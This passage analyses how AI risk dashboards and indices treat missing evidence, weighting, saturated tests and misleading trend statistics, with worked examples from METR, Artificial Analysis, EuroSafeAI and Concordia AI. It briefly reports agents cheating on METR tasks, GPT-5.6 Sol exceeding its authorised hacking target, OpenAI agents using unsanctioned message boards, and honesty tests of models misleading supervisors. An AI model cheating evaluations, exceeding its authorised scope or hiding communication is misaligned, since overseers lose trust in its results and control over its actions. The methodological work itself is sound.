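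In an invented example, one model has a safety score of 90 and a capability score of 58, and another has 70 and 38. At *w* = 0, the first model leads by 90 to 70. At *w* = 0.5, the first scores √(90 × 42), or 61.5, and the second scores √(70 × 62), or 65.9. The second model moves ahead when *w* passes about 0.39.

The formula does not establish the right weight for capability, which depends on how the danger arises. Capability matters a great deal for a sophisticated cyber-attack, but much less for large volumes of crude propaganda. The slider applies one weight to every domain and uses a general capability index, so a model that improved at ordinary office work could look riskier in the same way as one that improved at hacking.

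No setting of the slider or the worst-case switch adds a domain that the team left out. General capability may partly make up for such gaps, because a more capable model is probably better at many dangerous things that nobody tested. But two models with the same *c* would receive the same adjustment even if only one could copy itself to another computer.

### Rules for missing evidence

An index can include a domain even if some companies have no score for it. The operator then has four main options, which can produce different rankings. In the next example, the numbers are again invented, and higher scores indicate greater safety. Company A has published scores of 80 and 70 on two tests and nothing on a third. Company B has published all three scores, with a mean of 67.

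| Rule for the missing score | Company A's index | Who ranks first | What the rule assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | 75 | A | A would do as well on the third test as on the other two |
| Estimate it from other companies, whose mean is 45 | 65 | B | A resembles the companies that published |
| Score it as failure | 50 | B | A would get zero |
| Show a blank | None | Nobody | Nothing |

Ignoring a gap has the same effect as filling it with the company's own average, which rewards a company for hiding its worst result. Scoring the gap as failure gives companies a strong reason to publish, but it misleads readers about a company that did well and kept the result private. Filling the gap with an estimate based on other companies' results is reasonable when data are missing by accident, but probably too generous when a company has seen its result and decided not to release it.

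Of the four options, leaving a missing score blank is the most honest way to report a single result, but it makes a total impossible to calculate. An operator who still wants to publish a total could give a range. Company A's index must lie between 50 and 83.3, and A ranks first only if its missing score is above 51. Readers can then judge how likely that is.

Emmerson and colleagues ran into a small version of this problem when they checked their automated graders against human raters. One grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, refused to score 12 of the sampled responses, and the published counts indicate that ten of these concerned CBRN. It agreed perfectly with the humans on the five CBRN responses it did score, but that agreement rate leaves out two-thirds of the CBRN sample, quite possibly including the most dangerous responses.

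One index can also use several rules. *Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026) scores AI governance in 135 countries with 38 indicators, which cover government policy, the work of civil society groups and background conditions such as the rule of law. The index does not assess individual AI systems or companies (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026, *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026*), so its scores don't directly measure how dangerous AI is. But its documentation is unusually thorough about missing evidence.

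If researchers find no AI policy on a given subject, the country gets zero for its policy frameworks. That rule makes sense for laws, which governments normally publish. Another 15 indicators come from outside datasets, and the team usually fills gaps in these with the mean for countries in the same region and income group. The estimates made little difference for most countries. But when auditors recalculated the ranking without them, Antigua and Barbuda moved by ten or more places, as did Palestine, which lacked data on eight of the 15 indicators.

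Under the third rule, a country avoids a penalty if researchers find no evidence that its government misused AI. The index reduces a country's score by 4% if they document one government use of AI that poses an unacceptable risk, such as social scoring, and by up to 10% if they document four or more. They found such cases in 35 countries. The other 100 lost nothing, although some may have had no journalists or campaigners able to expose misuse, a problem Adeleke and colleagues acknowledge. A repressive government could therefore avoid the penalty by suppressing the evidence.

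### Expert grades on the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute largely lets its seven expert reviewers decide how to treat missing evidence. Each reviewer reads the evidence and grades companies on whole domains, weighting the indicators as they see fit. The institute averages the reviewers' grades for each domain and then averages the six domains. It relies mainly on public information and admits that it has difficulty telling poor transparency from poor practice.

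The reviewers disagreed about how to handle missing information on governance and accountability. For DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some found little to evaluate, while others noted no reported retaliation against whistleblowers. All three companies received an F, so in practice missing information counted for little more than poor performance.

Companies can fill some of the gaps by answering the institute's survey, but only five of the nine did so for the July 2026 edition. xAI failed to respond for the first time since the index began. Taking part is one of the 37 indicators, so a company that does not reply can lose credit there and miss the chance to supply favourable evidence on others. This seems fair to a company with nothing to show, but it could make one that does good work privately look weaker than it is.

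The institute leaves some practices out for every company because so little information about them is public. One is spending on cybersecurity to protect model weights. Leaving it out saves the reviewers from guessing, but a company that guards its models well gets no credit for it.

The December 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index had 35 indicators, seven of them under "Current Harms". Four of those seven were benchmark results. The next edition kept all 35 indicators and added two to that domain, on safety incidents and military use. If reviewers weighted the indicators equally, the benchmarks' weight in the domain score would have fallen from 57% to 44%.

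The change should make the domain more realistic. According to the Future of Life Institute, documented harms such as the sexualised images from Grok and the deaths alleged in lawsuits against chatbot makers lowered the grades of companies with strong benchmark results. The institute still lists several harms that this domain doesn't capture well, including damage to users' independent thinking, environmental costs and concentration of power.

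An added indicator may not count equally for every company. The institute reports that reviewers explicitly weighed military use only for Anthropic, although xAI and Mistral were also pursuing defence work. Fixed weights would prevent this, but grading by judgement has the advantage that an expert can give extra weight to an incident that matters more than the formula's designer expected.

### Leaving out one indicator at a time

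Statisticians can test how much a ranking depends on each indicator by recalculating the ranking with only that indicator left out. Auditors ran this leave-one-out test on the Global Index on Responsible AI. The share of a country's electricity that comes from low-carbon sources had the largest effect. Removing it moved countries by a total of 34 places, or an average of about a quarter of a place per country. Cultural and linguistic diversity came next with 30 places, followed by access to redress with 24.

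An indicator about power stations affects a ranking of AI governance more than any other indicator does, although its weight is only 3%. Adeleke and colleagues report that its correlation with the rule of law, the other background indicator in its part of the index, is just 0.14. Removing an indicator that correlates strongly with the others has little effect, but removing one that correlates weakly with them will reorder countries whose scores are close. The same should be true of indicators that were never included, so the omissions most likely to change a ranking concern dangers on which models differ in ways that the existing tests would not predict.

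The ranking was much more sensitive to other choices. Auditors recalculated it with different weights, scales and kinds of average, and even among the simpler methods, about a third of countries moved by more than ten places. South Africa, for example, ranks 77th, but its published range runs from 48th to 79th. Geometric averages changed the ranking most. With an ordinary mean, a country that scores 80 and 0 on two pillars ties with one that scores 40 on both, but a geometric mean ranks the second country higher. The published ranges leave out the geometric averages, so they understate how much the ranking depends on method.

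The table shows the same test on EuroSafeAI's four domains, with overall scores recalculated from the published domain scores for the four companies whose positions change.

| Domain left out | xAI | Z.ai | Meta | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.6 | 59.3 | 33.9 | 31.6 |
| CBRN | 57.6 | 58.1 | 32.7 | 32.4 |
| Cyber offence | 55.7 | 58.6 | 33.8 | 34.3 |
| Loss of control | 59.3 | 57.3 | 34.4 | 29.2 |
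| Harmful manipulation | 65.6 | 63.0 | 34.8 | 30.5 |

xAI and Z.ai change places if the index omits either CBRN or cyber offence, and Meta and DeepSeek do so if it omits cyber offence. The other five companies keep their positions whichever domain is missing.

Leave-one-out tests only cover indicators already in the index, but the rule for added indicators gives some idea of how a missing one could change the ranking. If EuroSafeAI added a fifth domain with equal weight, such as self-replication, Z.ai would overtake xAI if it scored more than about 1.2 points higher there. OpenAI would need to beat Anthropic by about 24 points to take first place, and the largest gap between those two companies in any existing domain is 11. Anthropic's first place therefore looks fairly secure against one missing domain, while the order of third and fourth is almost meaningless. An operator could publish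 these thresholds beside the ranking without running any new tests.

Outsiders can't do the same for individual indicators on the AI Safety Index, because the reviewers' weights and grades are private. Even the published domain grades are too coarse. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received the same letter grade in five of the six domains, and Alibaba received a higher one in the sixth, yet Z.ai has the higher overall score, 0.88 against 0.87. Differences in the unrounded grades presumably explain this.

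### What users understood

Thresholds and alternative settings help only if readers understand them. In EuroSafeAI's user survey, the 21 participants rated their agreement with 13 statements on a five-point scale. Emmerson and colleagues report how many gave each statement a 4 or 5.

| Statement, shortened | People who gave it 4 or 5, out of 21 |
|---|---|
| I understand what the score represents | 20 |
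| I can tell whether I am seeing the worst case or the average | 17 |
| I understand how capability weights affect the ranking | 16 |
| I understand how the choice of worst case or average can change how I interpret a ranking | 14 |
| I can distinguish missing measurements from poor performance | 12 |
| The dashboard makes clear that one score can't show an organisation is safe | 12 |
| I understand what the score does not represent | 10 |

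Nine people did not confidently report that they could tell a missing measurement from a bad one, so even an operator who shows a blank can't assume that readers will interpret it correctly.

The members of this small convenience sample may have been more interested in AI, or more patient with dashboards, than ordinary readers. Even if the 21 people had been chosen at random, a result of ten would be compatible with a true share from about 28% to 68%. The difference between the first and last rows is probably too large to be due to chance, but the exact proportions are not very reliable.

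Self-reports could also overstate or understate how well people understand the score. Someone who wrongly believes that the index covers every serious risk might confidently claim to understand it, while someone who has noticed the gaps might be more hesitant. The team didn't compare the dashboard with a simpler one, so we can't tell from the results whether its controls improved understanding. A stronger study would ask factual questions, such as whether a good grade for loss of control means that a model can't copy itself, and would randomly give half the participants a version that names the missing domains.

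## How coverage changes the trend over time

People who check a dashboard every few months mostly want to know whether the danger is growing, but the trend line can flatten, drop or climb for reasons unrelated to the models. The tests may have become too easy, or the operator may have replaced them or chosen a statistic that can move in only one direction.

### When a test runs out of hard tasks

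A test is *saturated* when scores are so close to its ceiling that it can no longer measure improvement. This is easy to spot on a test with a maximum score of 100%. METR's time horizons also have a ceiling, but it is harder to spot because they have no obvious maximum.

METR finds a model's 50% horizon by fitting a curve to its success rates on tasks of different lengths. To locate the point where the curve crosses 50%, METR needs tasks that the model usually completes and tasks that it usually fails. Its suite has 228 tasks, but only five of them take a skilled person 16 hours or more. If a model can do about half of those five, METR has almost no harder tasks to test it on, so METR calls readings above 16 hours unreliable.

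METR runs each task six times, but the repeats add less information than six independent trials would, because agents often get the same result each time. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third. It is therefore reasonable to treat each of the five longest tasks as a single pass or fail. An agent with a 50% chance of passing each one would pass at least four or at most one about 38% of the time, and in those cases METR's estimate would be far too high or too low.

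A flat line at this level can occur even when progress is very fast. Suppose one model has a true horizon of 40 hours, its successor has one of 160 hours, and the odds of success equal the horizon divided by the length of the task. The first model would complete 71% of 16-hour tasks and the second 91%. Over five such tasks, the successor would complete about one more on average, a difference that chance could easily hide even though the horizon had quadrupled.

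When a model nears the limit of what a benchmark can measure, the scoring rules can affect the result more than the model does. In June 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at anywhere from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored runs in which the agent cheated. That range spans more than four doublings, or about a year and a half of progress if horizons double every four months.

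Cheating could also distort a comparison between two models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test in which models face a difficult or impossible hacking task. Without production safeguards, Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, and its successor Astra never did. If both models could do a METR task honestly but Sol cheated on it, and METR counted cheating as failure, only Astra would get credit. Astra's longer horizon would then partly reflect better behaviour rather than greater skill.

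A missing reading is no more informative than a flat one. As of early September 2026, METR had added nothing to its chart since 8 May, and the models listed without a reading included Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5. METR warns readers not to treat the chart as a complete record of the most capable models. METR has limited capacity, an evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks, and it publishes only estimates it can stand behind. That last condition is sensible, but estimates are now hardest to defend for the most capable models. A gap in the chart may therefore mean that METR was busy, or that the model was too capable for the test to measure reliably.

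Critics have also accused METR of the opposite bias. *How to game the METR plot*, a forum post, argues that the shape of the fitted curve almost guarantees that a model which solves one more task will continue the upward trend, and that METR adds only models it expects to advance the frontier. The first point has some merit when there are few long tasks, because each one then has a large effect. The second is overstated, since METR's log includes open models such as DeepSeek-V3 and gpt-oss-120b. In any case, a chart of the best models should rise when a better one appears, and it would mislead only readers who took it for a chart of typical models.

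Adding more long tasks would help only temporarily. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes how the suite grew in January from 170 tasks to 228, which raised the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Just over three months later, METR had to add the warning about 16 hours.

The choice of statistical model also matters more as fewer hard tasks remain. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one mistake in the curve-fitting reduced recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, and earlier models' by less. If horizons double every four months, a 20% cut equals about 39 days of progress, which hardly affects the long-term trend. But it is a large error when comparing two leading models. METR says it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

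### When the tests change

Most operators replace a test once it is saturated. For example, Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own tests of AI models, dropped a set of hard science questions called GPQA Diamond from its Intelligence Index on 4 September 2026, saying that models had saturated it (Artificial Analysis, 2026). New tests can tell the best models apart again, but scores from before and after the change no longer belong on the same trend line.

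GPT-6 Astra scored 61.2 on version 4.1.1 of the Artificial Analysis index and 53 on version 4.3, which appeared within days, although the model had not become worse. The top score fell even further in January 2026, from 73 to 50, when the company moved to version 4.0, according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked*. Artificial Analysis lists nine versions for 2026, some with new tests and some with only new grading methods.

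Changing the grader can be enough to move a score. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reported a score of 61 for Claude Opus 5 at its launch. The same model scored 63 after an August update in which Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded the language models that do the grading and revised one of the tests.

An operator can separate a change in the scale from a change in the models by scoring the same models on both versions. OpenAI's launch page for Astra lists scores for five models on version 4.1.1, and Artificial Analysis published scores for the same models on version 4.3.

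| Model | Version 4.1.1 | Version 4.3 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.7 | 53 | −12.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63.1 | 51 | −12.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 62.1 | 50 | −12.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 61.2 | 53 | −8.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.9 | 47 | −13.9 |

Someone following OpenAI's best model would have seen 60.9 for Sol and then 53 for Astra, an apparent fall of 7.9 points. With both models scored on both versions, it is possible to split that fall into two parts. One way is to compare the models on the old tests and then move Astra to the new ones:

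53 − 60.9 = (61.2 − 60.9) + (53 − 61.2) = 0.3 − 8.2

The other is to move Sol to the new tests first and then compare the models there:

53 − 60.9 = (53 − 47) + (47 − 60.9) = 6 − 13.9

Astra scores higher than Sol on both versions, and the change of scale accounts for the fall. But Astra's lead is 0.3 points on the old tests and 6 on the new ones. The two leads would be equal if version 4.3 had lowered every model's score by the same number of points. The new version also gives more credit for things Astra does well, so no single conversion factor can join the two series.

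Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) shows where Astra's 6-point lead over Sol comes from. Astra beats Sol by 19 points on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a harder set of computing tasks added in version 4.3. This test has a weight of 10%, so it adds 1.9 points to the lead. Astra's hallucination rate on a knowledge test is 51%, against 92% for Sol, and this measure has a weight of 5%, so it adds about 2 points. On a test of professional work in 44 occupations, Astra does slightly worse than Sol.

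Version 4.2, which lasted only a few days, put the lead at 4 points, so readers saw three different figures for the same improvement within about a week. The later versions are probably better measures, because they have harder tasks and give more weight to private questions, which developers can't easily train their models on. Artificial Analysis also said it had held back updates to keep the index stable through several major launches. Updating often breaks the series often, but an operator who waits may be using saturated tests when an important model arrives.

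Changes to one index can also affect other dashboards. EuroSafeAI's capability slider uses the Artificial Analysis index, so a change of version could raise or lower a model's adjusted safety score. With the slider at 0.5, a model with a safety score of 80 and Sol's capability scores would have an adjusted score of √(80 × 39.1), or 55.9, under version 4.1.1 of the index and √(80 × 53), or 65.1, under version 4.3. The adjusted score would rise by more than nine points because another organisation had made its tests harder.

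Changes in coverage can also change the gap between groups of models. Version 5.0 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index came out in late October 2026, with 60% of its weight on private tests or hidden answers. IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026) reports that the gap between the leading model and the best open-weight model (one whose weights anybody can download) grew from 3 points to 12. The article notes that the open models had not suddenly become worse. The 12-point figure also counts Kimi K3.1 Pro as open, although its developer had not yet released the weights. Among models that people could already download, the best score was 32, which was 26 points behind the leader. A policymaker asking how far open models trail the frontier could therefore have been told 3, 12 or 26 points. The 3 and the 12 come from different tests, and the 26 uses a stricter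 definition of "open".

Rescoring takes money and continued access to old models. A full run of the index cost $9,940 for Claude Fable 5, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much*, so rescoring ten such models would cost almost $100,000. Operators often rescore only some old models. Raschka (2026), who maintains a gallery of model designs, found Artificial Analysis pages for 87 of its 110 entries, but only 15 had a version 5.0 score by 2 November. He displays the old and new scores separately and never uses an old score to fill a gap in the new ranking.

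Artificial Analysis also publishes a Progress Index, which places major language models released since November 2022 on one continuous scale. According to IT之家, its design is partly modelled on Epoch AI's. The Progress Index is better for tracking long-term trends than the Intelligence Index, which is meant for comparing current models, but it still needs enough shared tests to connect old models with new ones.

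### When a general index hides one fast-moving domain

Even when its tests stay the same and scores still have room to rise, an index can show steady progress while one dangerous capability grows quickly. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one measure of general ability. *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which uses data up to December 2025, put growth in the best score at about 15 points a year. Epoch's September 2026 figures gave 14 points a year since September 2024, so general progress had stayed close to its earlier pace. But in May 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported cyber results above the institute's own earlier trend.

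The two findings are compatible but hard to compare. Epoch measures points on a statistical scale, and the institute measures how long a task takes a person. If every five points on Epoch's index corresponded to a doubling of task length, a steady gain of 15 points a year would mean tasks eight times as long each year, and a chart in hours would curve sharply upwards without any acceleration. The institute's result is stronger evidence of acceleration than such a curve, because it compared the recent growth rate with an earlier one. Still, readers can compare each series only with its own past, and can't say how many times faster cyber ability is advancing than general ability.

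The two organisations also cover different models. Epoch's figures run to September and include only models with results on enough of its benchmarks. The institute's May report covers models it tested itself and came out before OpenAI released Astra. Some of the difference between the trends could come from the choice of models or dates.

A cleaner comparison uses the same two models for both kinds of measurement. OpenAI published the results below for Sol and Astra when it launched Astra.

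| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, version 4.1.1 | 60.9 | 61.2 |
| SEC-Bench Pro | 79.1% | 85.4% |
| ExploitGym | 30.3% | 42.4% |
| ExploitBench | 78.5% | 100% |
| SRE-Bench, one attempt | 55.9% | 88.0% |
| ExploitBench, vulnerabilities from June to August 2026 | 5.5% | 39.0% |

ExploitBench and ExploitGym test whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. SRE-Bench tests whether it can work out what a program does without seeing the source code. OpenAI built the last test in the table from recent flaws because older ones might have been in the models' training data. On that test, Astra succeeded about seven times as often as Sol, while the general index hardly changed. The table also includes the original ExploitBench, which is saturated, and its replacement. A successor to Astra can't beat 100% on the original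 but could still improve a great deal on the new version.

These are OpenAI's own cyber results, and the company has a commercial interest in showing a large improvement. But it also published a general score that put Astra behind three Anthropic models. The gain on SEC-Bench Pro was only about six points, so a single cyber score would also hide some of the variation. ExploitBench and ExploitGym were run without production safeguards, and the public version of Astra refuses advanced cyber requests. The results are therefore better evidence of what the model can do than of what an ordinary customer could get from it.

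Gains in cyber ability barely move the general index because security makes up so little of it. Version 4.3 has no dedicated cyber test, and security is one of seven subjects in Terminal-Bench 4.0, which has 10% of the weight. If the seven subjects had equal shares, security would make up about 1.4% of the index. A model that went from failing every security task to passing them all would then gain about 1.4 points, which many readers would take for noise.

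Narrower indices can help. Epoch also publishes a version of its index for software engineering only. The Decoder reported that Claude Opus 5 trailed Claude Fable 5 by 159 to 161 on the general index and tied with it at 161 on the software version. A two-point gap is too small to show much, but the software version is more relevant to someone worried about hacking. A dashboard for cyber risk should lead with cyber results and show the general index as background.

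### Record highs on Concordia AI's platform

Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform avoids this kind of dilution by reporting its four domains separately. Concordia AI describes it as the first platform in China to focus on catastrophic risks.

Concordia AI gives each model a Capability Score and a Safety Score in each domain, and combines them into a Risk Index that is higher for models with more dangerous abilities and weaker safeguards. The platform marks a "Risk Pareto Frontier" of models for which no other model has both a higher Capability Score and a lower Safety Score. Most of these are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models score far higher on capability than other models but about the same on safety.

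Suppose a risk index multiplied a model's capability score by the share of safety points it missed. A model with a capability score of 50 and a safety score of 70 out of 100 would get 50 × 0.3, or 15. A reasoning model with a capability score of 80 and the same safety score would get 24. The index would rise by 60% even though the safeguards were no worse.

The main claim of the platform's first report is that risk rose sharply in the year to the third quarter of 2025. The table's second column gives the increase in the highest Risk Index any model had reached to date.

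| Domain | Rise in the highest index so far | Examples of the underlying results |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | 31% | Top score rose from 55.4 to 91.7 at exploiting vulnerabilities, and from 25 to 40 in hacking contests |
| Biological risks | 38% | Four models beat human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols; on one test, 35% of models refused fewer than a fifth of harmful requests |
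| Chemical risks | 17% | Knowledge scores rose slightly; refusal rates barely improved |
| Loss of control | 50% | On the MASK honesty test, four models scored above 80 and 30% of models scored below 50 |

The second column contains *cumulative maxima*, the highest values recorded up to each date, so its values can never fall. The next example is invented and has two new models each quarter.

| Quarter | Risk scores of the new models | Average of the new models | Highest score so far |
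|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40 and 50 | 45 | 50 |
| Second | 30 and 60 | 45 | 60 |
| Third | 25 and 45 | 35 | 60 |
| Fourth | 20 and 40 | 30 | 60 |

The highest score so far rises by 20% over the year, while the average risk of new models falls by a third. Even if every developer solved its safety problems in the fourth quarter, the last column would still show 60.

Concordia AI's results partly fit this pattern. The GPT and Claude families kept consistently low risk indices in every domain. The indices for DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax models rose early and then declined in cyber offence, biological risks and chemical risks. Grok's index rose steeply in loss of control, and Hunyuan's rose steeply in biological risks. Concordia AI reports this directly below its headline, but someone who saw only the four percentages would probably assume that most developers' models were becoming more dangerous.

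A record can also occur by luck. Suppose that half the models on a platform came out in the past year and that risk had no trend at all. One of the newer models would still have the highest score half the time. If the four domains were independent, the chance of newer models holding the record in all of them would be 0.5⁴, or about 6%, and it would be about 20% if two-thirds of the models were recent. The true chance is higher, because a generally capable model can set records in several domains at once. The four records are therefore moderate evidence of a real increase, and the steep rises on individual cyber tests strengthen that evidence.

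The cumulative maximum is the right statistic for some purposes. An attacker can choose the most useful model available, and a developer can't recall an open-weight model after people have downloaded it. Concordia AI found that open-weight models were generally on a par with proprietary ones in capability and safety, so a model that sets a dangerous record may well remain available. But if a company withdraws a risky model, it stays in the cumulative maximum even though most people can no longer use it. An operator could show the highest score among models still available, to help people plan defences, alongside the median score across developers' latest models, to show whether developers are improving.

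The percentage increases can't be used to rank the domains. A rise from 10 to 15 is 50% and a rise from 60 to 70 is about 17%, but the second adds twice as many points and ends much higher. The largest of the four increases also depends on the least direct evidence, because an honesty test may reveal that a model would mislead its supervisors but can't show whether it could escape from them. The results stop in the third quarter of 2025, so they include no models released in 2026, and the method is now more useful than the reported levels for understanding the present.

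### When an old risk looks new

A dashboard operator can create a false alarm by starting to measure something that has been happening for years. The first reading appears as a new line, often a high one, and readers may mistake the date of the first measurement for the date the danger began.

OpenAI built its test of whether models exceed their authorised targets after the attack on Hugging Face, and its launch table gives results for only Sol and Astra. Sol's 48% is alarming, but without earlier models in the table, readers can't tell whether Sol was worse than its predecessors or whether OpenAI had only just started testing for this behaviour. OpenAI's agents were already using unsanctioned message boards in May, so at least some related behaviour predates the test. The fall to 0% for Astra is easier to interpret because OpenAI compared both models on the same benchmark.

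The confusion is worse if the operator adds the new reading to an index. If three domains each score 30 and a fourth enters at 70, the average jumps from 30 to 40. A chart without a note would show risk rising by a third in one month, even though the fourth domain might have stood at 70 for years. When statisticians add a product to a price index, they usually calculate the index for both the old and new baskets over an overlapping period and link the two series there, so that the new product affects the index only through later changes in its price. A dashboard operator could do the same to keep the addition from distorting the trend, but the index would then not show how high the new domain was when it entered.

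A better remedy is to run the new test on old models. The Safety Index that Artificial Analysis announced on 1 December 2026 measures how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. Testing a few models from 2024 and 2025 would show whether a poor score in the first edition was a recent decline or a long-standing weakness. Anyone with a copy of an old open-weight model can still run it, but companies would have to keep old proprietary models available to evaluators after withdrawing them from customers. Where nobody can run the old models, the dashboard operator can start the trend line at the first test and label the earlier period "not measured" instead of showing it as zero.
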